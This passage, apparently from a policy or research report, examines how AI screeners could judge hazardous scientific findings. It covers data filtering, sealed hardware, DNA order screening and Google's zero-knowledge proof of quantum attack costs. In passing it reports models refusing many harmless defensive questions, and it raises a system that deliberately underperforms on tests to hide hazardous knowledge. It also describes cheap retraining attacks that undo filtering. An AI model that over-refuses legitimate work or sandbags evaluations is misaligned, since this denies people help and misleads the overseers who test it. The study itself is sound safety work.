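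The researchers split the score because experts disagreed about overall danger. Three doctoral candidates rated answers to 173 questions, spending about an hour and a half on each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.57 for a single harm rating, 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk. A single rating hides the fact that one expert may worry most about a workable recipe for something minor and another about a vague account of something terrible.

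Splitting the question also helped AI judges. The table gives the agreement between the experts and one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a similar scale.

| What the model rated | Asked directly | With the step-by-step method |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Net-new risk | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Overall score | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The first two rows are the fairer comparison. For the overall score, Li and colleagues combined the experts' ratings with the same formula and severity levels that the step-by-step method uses. This gives the method an advantage over a judge that has never seen the formula.

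Researchers altered key values in answers so that the procedures would no longer work. The step-by-step score fell by 27%, while the ratings from judges that gave a single overall rating hardly changed. Many AI judges evidently rate how dangerous a text sounds without checking whether the procedure would work.

Adding E and N makes the formula less suitable for a screener. A complete recipe that anyone can already find online (E = 4, N = 1) gets five-eighths of the maximum score for its severity, even though releasing it would add very little harm. A rule based on counterfactual rarity would therefore rate it near zero.

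The rating method also creates new hazards. To judge executability, an AI model first lists ten things that a working answer would have to contain and marks the essential ones. To judge net-new risk, it extracts up to ten technical claims from the answer and searches the web for each. For an unpublished finding, the checklist would outline the finding's method, and the searches would reveal its main claims to whoever runs the search engine. Rating a finding more carefully in this way creates more copies of it. The screener would have to work offline and delete its checklists afterwards.

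Refusals were a poor substitute for a rating. The harmless questions used the same alarming words as the hazardous ones but asked about detection, defence or emergency response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 75% of the harmless questions and 55% of the hazardous ones. OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of the hazardous questions, but a version that searches the web and writes long reports refused only 45%. A danger rating for a model on its own may therefore not hold once somebody gives the model tools.

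### Testing a screener with harmless stand-ins

An evaluator can test a screener by using harmless experiments and labeling some of their results dangerous, so nobody has to produce a dangerous finding.

One task in *Science Prediction Universe* compares 13 chemical reactions that differ only in one additive. An evaluator could tell the screener that the harm is 100 if the ninth additive gives the highest yield and 1 if any other does, and that it should block the experiment if the expected harm exceeds 20. A screener that considers all 13 additives equally likely to give the highest yield calculates an expected harm of 8.6 and allows the experiment. It would block the experiment only if it gave the ninth additive more than about a 19% chance. The evaluator knows which additive gave the highest yield, and can repeat the exercise over many experiments to count how often the screener wrongly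 allows or wrongly blocks one. The harm values are arbitrary, so a leaked test would not help anyone cause harm.

The same experiments can show how many bits of each finding the screener possesses. The evaluator should measure this when the screener answers quickly, when it has several hours to compute, and after training it on similar results.

To test whether a screener can predict results, evaluators need results it hasn't seen. They can use findings published after its training data ended, as *SciPredict* did, but a screener with web access might still find them. In the public tasks of *Science Prediction Universe*, agents disclosed in 42% of their reports that they remembered some relevant result, and in 42 runs the agent identified the source study. Runs in which a search tool returned something identifying the study didn't score clearly higher, but using unpublished experiments removes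 the doubt about whether the screener has seen the results.

The number of tests also matters. A screener that catches all 100 experiments whose results were declared dangerous could still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

Stand-in tests measure how well AI systems foresee results, but only in harmless fields. For hazardous fields, evaluators have used proxy questions about neighbouring or background knowledge. These questions are safe to ask, and someone with the dangerous knowledge could probably answer them. The best-known example is WMDP, a 2024 recall test with 3,668 multiple-choice questions in three fields. A high score is a reason to suspect that a model holds knowledge beyond what the questions cover.

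### Errors that these tests miss

Neither kind of test measures the ability that matters most, foreseeing new results in a hazardous field. Combining the tests doesn't solve this, because a screener might predict battery chemistry well and know many facts about pathogens, yet still be unable to predict the result of an experiment on pathogens. Skill at prediction may not transfer between fields, since in the biology study the ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones did not carry over even from one area of biology to another.

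A refusal can also look like ignorance. When *Science Prediction Universe* counted every refusal as the worst possible score, Opus 5.5 dropped from first place to second-last, though its knowledge was the same. Likewise, a system that deliberately answers a test badly would appear to lack hazardous knowledge even if it had all of it.

Tests that use declared harm values show whether a screener can apply a harm function but not whether it could construct one. To construct one for a real case, it would have to judge who might misuse a result, what equipment they would need and whether a countermeasure exists. Those judgements call for expert ratings like those in *SciHazard*, and experts can rate only the answers that somebody is willing to show them.

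Published experiments are also a biased sample, because journals prefer results that worked and seem important. Testing a screener on them therefore covers few failures or accidental discoveries like the one in the mousepox case. An evaluator who lists the possible results in advance will usually omit such outcomes.

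## Using a screener that lacks the knowledge or does not keep it

A screening body worried about what its screener knows can guard the screener more closely or use one that holds less information worth stealing. Developers can train an AI model without hazardous material, so that it never learns the background it would need to foresee a dangerous result. Alternatively, the screening body can have an ordinary model examine a finding and give a verdict, then delete every record of what the model was shown.

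### Training without the hazardous material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 sensitive documents and flagged any training document containing at least two. For the strictly filtered model, they removed every flagged document, which excluded about 8% of the main training text. Another model's late training included some flagged documents that a classifier had judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training.

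O'Brien and colleagues checked the result with the biology questions in WMDP, the recall test for hazardous background knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of them right, so a model can score well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and their knowledge of unrelated subjects showed no clear loss.

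The ignorance was also hard to undo. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the excluded kind of text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Still, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such an attack costs less than $100 in computing, if the attacker has suitable text and knows how to use it.

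Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rewriting an unfiltered model's weights in a form that leaves its answers unchanged can make it slower to train on hazardous text than a filtered model. This held only for a limited kind of attack. Still, evaluators should test a filtered screener both before and after a small amount of retraining.

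Filtering seems to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. Their largest filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

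### What an ignorant screener can judge

Filtered models can still use hazardous material given to them in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This ability is a weakness when a company releases a model to the public, but a screening body depends on it, because it lets the model judge a candidate result that it could not have proposed.

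In the example of the eight additives, the body could ask a filtered model how much harm would follow if additive 3 worked, then ask the same about the other seven. The answers make up a harm function, but they don't include the chance that each additive works, so another party has to supply that predictive distribution. If that party is a closely guarded model, it can collect the eight harm ratings and calculate the expected harm, and the filtered screener never learns which additive the guarded model rates most likely to work.

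When a manuscript is finished, its authors supply the finding, so nobody has to predict it. Whether the finding is predicted or supplied, someone other than the screener possesses it, but the body gains a screener that it can copy or lend to other institutions at less risk.

A screener without background material will probably give crude harm ratings. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered models could, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. They were probably separating familiar text from unfamiliar text, which takes no knowledge of medicine. A screener like this could flag everything in the removed field and still fail to pick out the one proposal that should be blocked. A rating that covers a very broad class has the same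 weakness.

How developers filter training data also affects how much harmless work the screener stops. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model whose training data had individual tokens removed refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model whose data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

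A reference library could supply the background knowledge that the screener lacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a store of dual-use knowledge only when the model is serving trusted users. A screener could have the same kind of access during a review and lose it afterwards. The library would need guarding, but it could consist entirely of published work. Someone who stole only the screener would not get the library.

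One safeguard that works well for public models would ruin this arrangement. *Circuit breaking* is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It stopped the filtered models from answering even when the abstract was in the prompt, so a screener with this safeguard couldn't judge a hazardous result that somebody showed it. (None of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.)

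*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a designated part of the weights, which developers can then delete. One training run produces both a full and a reduced version, so a screening body could distribute the reduced version and keep the full one under guard for difficult cases. The tests removed harmless substitutes for hazardous knowledge, such as a model's knowledge of Spanish. The method probably shares the weakness that a model can still use hazardous material supplied in the prompt.

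*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share so many words and concepts that removing one damages the other. It therefore leaves hazardous sentences in the training text and puts a special marker before each. A screener trained this way should be better informed, but it possesses everything the marked sentences contain.

### What a filtered model can still work out

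Removing a fact from the training data doesn't remove the evidence for it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". None of the known cities was within 2,000 km of it. The distances together fit Paris, but no single document was enough to identify it. When asked which country City 50337 was in, or what people commonly ate there, the model answered correctly far more often than by chance. In another task, models trained only on a mathematical function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

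The models reached these conclusions without writing any reasoning. GPT-3.5 did worse when it read up to 200 of the same statements in its prompt and had to answer immediately, so the inference probably happened during training, where no auditor could read it. The inference was also unreliable, and the model never learned some of the functions. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both attempted, and both are now several generations old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines the related ability to use facts from earlier training to explain data given later.

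A filter that misses a few sentences in a million documents could leave enough for a model to learn some of a hazardous field. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrase in English documents.

These experiments concern facts that somebody already knew. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models predict what a laboratory will find, which is closer to a screener's task. They trained protein models with and without viral data and had them rank mutations by their predicted effects. They compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on virus proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral data. It rose by 0.071 for models trained without it, although their developers had removed every protein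 labelled as viral.

More than a third of the improvement therefore remained after filtering, though the estimate is imprecise (the 95% range is 13% to 60%). The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is why filtering looks more effective on large models. But the filtered models also became better at predicting results in a field they had not been trained on. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less.

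*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* explains how this is possible. If a filter is complete, the mutual information between the excluded data and the model's weights is zero. That does not guarantee that the model lacks knowledge of the subject, because permitted data can support the same task. A model that has never read a paper on the eight additives might still work out from ordinary chemistry that additive 3 is the most likely to succeed.

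A result that a model works out for itself may at least be hard to recognise as correct. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that discoveries lie on a narrow frontier of plausible conjectures, which doesn't fully separate them from the false statements that models invent. A thief who asked a filtered screener for dangerous methods would get true and false ones mixed together. This mixing helps only if testing the methods takes a lot of time or resources. If one suggestion in ten is right and each test takes an afternoon, the thief has a good chance of success within a couple of weeks.

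### Looking and then forgetting

The idea of a screener that forgets comes from attempts to solve Arrow's disclosure paradox, in which a buyer cannot value information without receiving it. Arrow thought legal protection helps only partly, because employees move between firms and any productive use of information reveals some of it. Both problems apply to screening, since human reviewers change jobs and a verdict uses the finding and so reveals some of it.

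The paradox assumes that a buyer can't forget what he has seen. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human buyer with a language model that can, in a simulated market for passages from 725 research papers. The buyer agent received a question and a budget, and sellers responded with the full text of relevant passages and a price for each. The agent read the passages and decided which to buy. The market then erased the rest from the agent's memory, so it could write its answer using only the passages it had bought.

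The agents chose better when they could read the passages instead of only the titles. Llama 2 and GPT-4 bought only the best passage about 17% to 18% more often, and GPT-3.5 did so about 5% more often. A GPT-4 judge also rated the answers higher for the same spending. Without inspection, the answers stopped improving once the agent had spent about 50 credits. The agents weren't ideal judges, since their choices also depended on the order in which they saw the passages.

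In this market, the software erased information from the buyer agent's memory, and the agent had no control over this except that it kept whatever it found valuable. A screener's memory should also be erased by software, but it should lose every finding and keep only the verdict. The experiment also relied on the market's operator being honest, which is not enough protection for a dangerous finding.

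*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) therefore moves the inspection into a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into it, and the inventor's agent reveals the whole invention. If the agents agree on a price, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor, and otherwise it deletes everything.

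The paper is economic theory, and its main theorem assumes that the agents serve their owners perfectly and that the hardware is secure enough for the secret. Then the only equilibrium is full disclosure followed by a sale. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with investment and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without the hardware, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 40, and the investor gets nothing. With the hardware, they split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30.

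To protect more valuable secrets, the parties can divide the secret among several providers of sealed hardware, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. If each breach has a probability p of detection and a provider that is caught loses C, the most valuable secret the arrangement can protect is worth

Φ = k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With a single provider, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, the limit is $10 million. If three providers would have to collude, it rises to $210 million.

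This calculation suits commercial secrets better than dangerous ones. It compares what thieves would earn with what they would lose, and leaves out the harm to everyone else. A hostile government might pay a provider's penalty many times over, and some attackers don't care about penalties. The model also caps the buyer's budget, which limits the damage from an agent's mistakes, but nothing comparable limits the damage when a screener wrongly answers "allow".

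A screener that inspects the whole finding can notice a danger that nobody thought to ask about, which is an important advantage over getting answers to selected questions about a secret. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who learns only that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift, and receives an elephant. Full inspection matters because class ratings and harm questions tend to miss surprising results.

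AI systems can use sealed hardware properly only if they know whether they are inside it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this on ten models. Each model played an inventor's agent describing an invention to a buyer, and a judge model scored how much the agent disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the researchers told the model | Average disclosure |
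|---|---|
| The environment is not sealed | 0.30 |
| The environment is sealed | 0.45 |
| It is sealed, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| It is sealed, but the security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. After a successful one, seven disclosed more than they had when given only the claim, and three disclosed less. An AI scientist that had to hand its findings to a sealed screener might hold back details even in a secure environment, so the screener would rate an incomplete finding. It might also reveal too much to an impostor, since an unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by almost half.

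### Received findings and derivable findings

A language model's weights don't change when it answers a question. If nobody saves the conversation, the next instance of the model starts without it, which is why Bottazzi and Park call the process stateless. LawZero's design for a Scientist AI likewise keeps no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues add that the Predictor's training depends only on its starting assumptions and a fixed dataset. Its answers therefore never feed back into its weights, and the Predictor itself doesn't retain a finding that passes through the guardrail.

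Deleting the conversation removes only what the screener learned from outside, because a fresh instance with the same weights can derive again whatever the screener worked out itself. So it makes sense to distinguish a *received* finding, which someone showed to the screener, from a *derivable* one, which the screener can reach from its own weights.

A screener can derive part of most findings and learns the rest by seeing them, and the measure of possession gives the size of each part. If an outsider assigns the true result probability p, and the screener assigns it probability q before seeing the finding, the outsider lacks log2(1/p) bits. The screener can derive log2(q/p) of those bits and gets the other log2(1/q) from the finding. When the session ends, it loses only the bits it got from the finding.

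| Finding | Screener's probability for the true result | Bits an outsider lacks | Derivable | Received, then forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of eight additives works, no favourite | 12.5% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Which of eight additives works, favourite correct | 65% | 3 | 2.38 | 0.62 |
| Whether one named method works | 97% | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Which of a million candidates works, no favourite | 0.0001% | 19.9 | 0 | 19.9 |

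Forgetting thus protects the result of a huge search well, but gives almost no protection to a result that the screener could have predicted. A better scientific model can derive more of a finding without being shown it, so forgetting will protect fewer findings as AI systems improve. Filtering a model's training data lowers q for results in the removed field. The screener then has to receive bits it could otherwise have derived, and it can forget the bits it receives. A filtered model inside sealed hardware would therefore protect more than either measure alone, provided that hints left in its training data don't raise q again.

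Whether a fresh instance possesses a result also depends on how long the derivation takes compared with the experiment. If a Scientist AI needs a month of computing to derive what a laboratory could find in a week, a fresh instance doesn't possess the result in any useful sense, and deleting the first instance's working is worthwhile. Deletion achieves almost nothing if the derivation takes a minute.

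A received finding can also become derivable later. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, humans add experimental results to the system's data before the next round. Once a screened finding enters that data, the next version of the Predictor will have that knowledge from the start. To prevent this, the people who run the cycle would have to keep dangerous results out of the training data. Even then, related results would leave hints of the kind that Treutlein and colleagues studied.

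### Trust, accuracy and signs of failure

A body that relies on filtering has to trust that the developers recognised the hazardous material and that the remaining text doesn't imply it. The developers have to be right about a whole field, including results that nobody has thought of yet. A body that relies on forgetting has to trust the hardware, its operator and the software that deletes the session. These are narrower things to check, but a mistake exposes actual findings instead of background knowledge. Stephenson and colleagues accept that real hardware has flaws and suggest extra protection against people with physical access to it.

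Filtering makes the screener less accurate in every case from the removed field. Forgetting doesn't reduce accuracy within a single review, because the screener can use all its knowledge until the session ends, but it causes problems across reviews. A user can identify an additive by asking three yes-or-no questions in separate reviews, and each will look harmless to a screener that can't remember the previous ones. The screener also can't learn from its errors, and an applicant who appeals against a "block" has to submit the finding again. Recording each verdict and the broad class of the experiment would partly fix these problems at a modest risk.

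Testing can reveal failures of filtering before anyone uses the screener. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) asks models trained only on old texts about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked into the training data. An evaluator could similarly ask a filtered screener harmless questions from the removed field. If it correctly answers a question about a scientific result, it might have derived the result instead of reading it, but it possesses the result either way.

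The test doesn't work on a model that only acts ignorant. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that instructing a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove what it knows, especially when later events bear on the question only indirectly. If a screening body tried to save money by telling an ordinary model to ignore its hazardous knowledge, the model's weights would still contain that knowledge and its verdicts would still depend on it.

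If a screener fails to forget a finding, there may be no sign of it. Bottazzi and Park ran their experiment on ordinary hardware to save time and money, and they point out that in a real sealed environment no outsider could read the replies to score them. A screening body could still check by hiding a long random number in a practice finding, then searching for it in logs, backups and the answers of later instances. No model can derive a random number, so if it turned up, something must have kept it. The search would not find a copy that an intruder had taken.

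## Checking a finding that stays hidden

A filtered or forgetful screener still sees each finding it judges. In some other procedures, one party holds the finding and another receives only a verdict, such as "this order matches nothing on the list" or "a method that uses this much computing power exists". DNA manufacturers can screen orders this way, and in 2026 a research team used such a procedure to announce a way to break a widely used type of encryption with less computing power.

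### Matching against a secret list

Companies that make DNA to order want to avoid producing anything dangerous. But an order may contain a customer's trade secrets, and a complete list of what to look for would be useful to an attacker. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that checks orders against a hazard list without revealing the list to the company or the order to the people who run the database.

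The system compares scrambled versions of both. A *hash* is a calculation that turns a text into a random-looking string of characters. The same text always produces the same hash, so two parties can look for matches by exchanging hashes. But SecureDNA compares short pieces of DNA, and with an ordinary hash an attacker could hash the possible pieces until one matched. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into the hash and gives the key to neither party. It splits the key among several separate computers, called *keyservers*.

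1. The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
2. The keyservers apply their shares of the key to the disguised pieces, without access to the pieces themselves or to the finished hashes.
3. The company's software removes the disguise, which leaves the keyed hash of each piece.
4. The company sends these hashes to a database that holds the hazard list in the same hashed form.
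5. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", along with a signed and dated record that the screening took place.

The keyservers also limit how many pieces they process, so nobody can try every possibility. To steal the key, an attacker would have to break into several keyservers before they next changed their shares of it.

The keyserver operators learn nothing about the order or the list. The database operators learn the order's length, which hashed entries it matches and whether it shares pieces with other orders, but they can't read any of the order itself. Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It denied about 0.4% of the genes, all of them closely related to the hazards they matched.

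An expert who discovers a new threat could add it to the database without revealing it to the operators or even to other contributors. The expert would hash the relevant pieces with the keyservers' help and submit only the hashes. A public list tells attackers which new threats the experts take seriously.

In 2026, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues reported weaknesses in how the parts of the SecureDNA system identified one another (*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*). The weaknesses could have exposed some of the list, and a later version of the software fixed the main one. SecureDNA's team told the researchers that it didn't consider the list's secrecy very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters more for the few new hazards that an expert might want to add quietly.

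An order can match the list only if somebody has already recognised the hazard and described it exactly. The list can therefore stop people from ordering a known danger, but it can't show whether an untested method is dangerous. When an order matches a public hazard, the reply shows which parts matched. The reply to a secret match is only a denial, but that alone could confirm a customer's suspicion. Limits on the number of queries stop an attacker who has to try everything, but do little against one who already has a short list of suspected hazards. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that it also monitors the system for unusual behaviour and intervenes when necessary.

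### A proof in place of the method

The second example involves elliptic-curve cryptography, which helps protect web traffic, private messages and cryptocurrencies. A large enough quantum computer could break it using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built such a machine, so people planning defences need to know how large it would have to be.

In March 2026, a team led by Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, could carry out the attack in minutes (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). This was nearly 20 times fewer qubits than earlier estimates. The team had designed two new *circuits*, or sequences of operations for a quantum computer, but it published only the computing resources the circuits require.

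The same researchers had previously published such circuits in full, but now thought detailed designs had become too useful to attackers. In ordinary computer security, researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after an embargo to allow time for a fix. The embargo can be longer when the flaw is hard to fix, and replacing elliptic-curve cryptography will be slow.

Babbush and colleagues thought saying nothing was also dangerous, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off replacing vulnerable systems. But publishing figures without evidence could also do harm, since an unfounded claim could damage the public confidence that a cryptocurrency's value depends on. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had consulted the US government. They urged other research teams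 to adopt the same approach.

The team used a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This looked like a good case for one, because defenders needed to know what resources the attack would take, not the circuits that attackers would need to carry it out.

### What Google proved

The proof covers only the most expensive step of the attack, called point addition. For the circuit that uses fewer qubits, the statement has three parts:

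- The team has a circuit with a particular published hash.
- The circuit needs at most 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected qubits, each made of many physical ones) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the costly operations that largely determine the running time.
- It gives the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs.

The full attack repeats this step 28 times, with about 200,000 extra gates each time. That comes to roughly 81 million gates, within the 90 million the team announced.

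To produce the proof, the team ran a public program on the secret circuit. The program calculated the circuit's hash and used the circuit's data to generate the 9,024 inputs. It then simulated the circuit on each input, checked the answer and counted the operations. Other software turned the record of this run into a short proof that the program had finished and every check had succeeded. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit.

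The circuit determines its own test inputs, so the team couldn't simply choose inputs that the circuit handled well. Testing a sample is enough because the attack tolerates occasional errors. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the attack fails at most 1% of the time. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99^9,024, which is less than one in 10^39.

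The test is much weaker against rarer errors. A circuit that was wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, and its designers could get a new set of inputs for each attempt by changing an irrelevant detail. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report that participants in a later public contest with a similar test did this. This weakness doesn't undermine Google's claim, which requires only that the circuit be nearly always right. But a screener often has to worry about one dangerous result among a million harmless ones, and a sample of 9,024 would usually miss it.

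The statement revealed two general features of the circuits' design as well as the resources they required. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged this, but both features were common in earlier work and they didn't expect either to surprise an attacker.

### A forged proof and a rediscovered method

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat Google's on every measure. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the company had exploited bugs in Google's checking program to get a forged proof through Google's verification, and had no better quantum circuit. Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version of their paper on April 15. The bugs did not affect the paper's scientific claims.

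The forged proof reported that the circuit used no Toffoli gates at all, which would have made an expert suspicious. A forger who wanted to deceive people could have chosen a more believable number. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the need for trust. People who would otherwise rely on scientists to examine the circuit have to rely on the programming language, the checking software and the cryptography instead. (The cryptography has an odd weakness here. Google's proof itself depends on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer powerful enough to carry out the attack could also forge the proof.)

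A forged proof could be worse for a screening body than no proof, because it might make a dangerous finding look safe. The best protection is probably to publish the checking program so outsiders can look for mistakes. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had released its simulator with good instructions.

The secret lasted about two months. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), André Schrottenloher published circuits that needed similar resources, with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He explained how they worked and released his code.

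Schrottenloher didn't need to extract anything from the proof because the Google team's earlier papers contained the main ideas, as Craig Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Gidney, a co-author of the Google paper, had found the more efficient method about a year before. Four months before announcing it, the team had published a related technique for a different quantum algorithm. The researchers knew that a reader could combine the published ideas, and they didn't expect the method to stay secret through the year.

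The zero-knowledge proof kept the circuits secret, but a capable specialist could already derive something very similar from public work with reasonable effort. Much less of the finding was therefore secret than Google's announcement suggested. A team that wants to hide a finding has to consider everything else it has published, including work on apparently unrelated problems.

Others soon improved on Google's circuit. Long and colleagues describe a public contest in which more than 100 participants, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the resources the point-addition circuit needs. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, so lower was better. The starting design scored 10.75 billion and Google's circuit about 2.99 billion. By July 26, 2026, the best entry had reached 1.50 billion.

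That comparison somewhat favors the contest entries, because the contest's version of the task was easier than the one in the full attack. Long and colleagues adapted the best entry to the harder version, and it still scored about 1.96 billion. They point out that none of these circuits is a complete attack. They published everything to help people assess the risk and to encourage a timely move to safer cryptography.

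The contest used the checking program that Google had written for its proof, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*. An AI agent could use the program to test and score each idea without an expert's help. So a screening body that publishes its checking software helps outsiders find bugs, but can also help them search for the hidden finding.

### Gidney's case for open publication

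Gidney agreed to the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise after others questioned whether publishing the circuits was wise. He now thinks the benefits of such proofs are negligible and that researchers should publish openly. According to EtherWorld, Justin Drake, another co-author, called the approach "academic censorship with ZK".

Gidney's first reason is that secrecy attracts attention. Few people work on quantum computing, so a famous secret could multiply the number working on a particular problem by a hundred. He mentions a public challenge that began as a direct result of the paper.

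He also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough for someone to find it. His example is the statistician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems because he thought they were homework. A researcher who knows an answer exists doesn't have to wonder whether the search is hopeless. Bostrom's concept of an idea hazard covers the same effect.

The third reason is coercion. A proof conceals the method but identifies the people who know it, so a criminal or a hostile government would know whom to threaten. Gidney thinks that if a powerful quantum computer already existed, it would be foolish to announce that you alone knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. Similarly, if an AI system holds the finding, thieves would learn from an announcement whose weights to steal.

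The events of 2026 fit Gidney's first two arguments, but they don't show how much either effect contributed. Schrottenloher knew that more efficient circuits existed and what resources they needed, but he could also read the team's earlier papers. One of those papers had been public for only four months when Google made its announcement, so someone might have made the connection soon anyway. A finding with no such earlier papers to build on might stay secret much longer.

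All three of Gidney's reasons are objections to announcing a finding while keeping its details secret, so a team can avoid them by either saying nothing or publishing everything. Google had a good reason to say something, because people choosing when to replace their cryptography needed to know what resources an attack would require. Publishing the circuits would also have done little immediate damage, since no existing machine could run them.

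Neither condition holds if an attacker could use the finding tomorrow and defenders could do nothing about it. Even a two-month delay might then be valuable, and silence would usually be safer than a proof or open publication. A better rule than Gidney's might be to announce a hidden finding only if the announcement would change how people protect themselves.

According to Trail of Bits, a zero-knowledge proof can persuade people that a fix is urgent, but some defenders also need the technical details. The company therefore thinks the details should still be published once people have had time to install the fix.

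### A warning without a proof

In December 2026, governments warned the public about findings without releasing them or any proof of them. On December 2, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries that affected the security of some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

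The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery existed and was new and valid. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its confirmation may not have been independent.

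Outsiders could test Google's claim to some extent, but they have to trust the agencies about theirs. In return, the agencies avoided publishing a precise statement that might guide a search. They revealed only that there was a weakness somewhere in a large field, while Google had told everyone which problem it had solved and how few resources the solution needed.

Each clarification still narrowed the possibilities. Whitehouse said that the discovery concerned algorithms already in use and was separate from Anthropic's research on next-generation encryption, published that week. Anyone looking for the weakness could therefore rule out that research. He refused to say whether quantum computers were involved, which left two very different kinds of attack to consider.

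The official advice probably gave away less. For years, agencies had been telling organisations to adopt quantum-resistant encryption, and many different discoveries could have led to the same advice. The US guidance did list methods to remove from sensitive networks, but it didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened them, and the government had never approved them for those networks. A screener can likewise recommend a precaution that would make sense whichever result was true.

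The warning also had the drawbacks Gidney describes. People who might never have looked for a weakness now know one exists. They also know that AI companies disclosed it, which may encourage them to use AI models to look for it.

### What a verdict reveals

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, but a series of statements can reveal the whole finding. Three well-chosen yes-or-no answers identify which of the eight additives works, even if the laboratory's proofs reveal nothing beyond those answers. Twenty answers are enough to identify one candidate among a million. A screening body therefore has to limit the total number of answers about each finding, including answers to different people who might share them.

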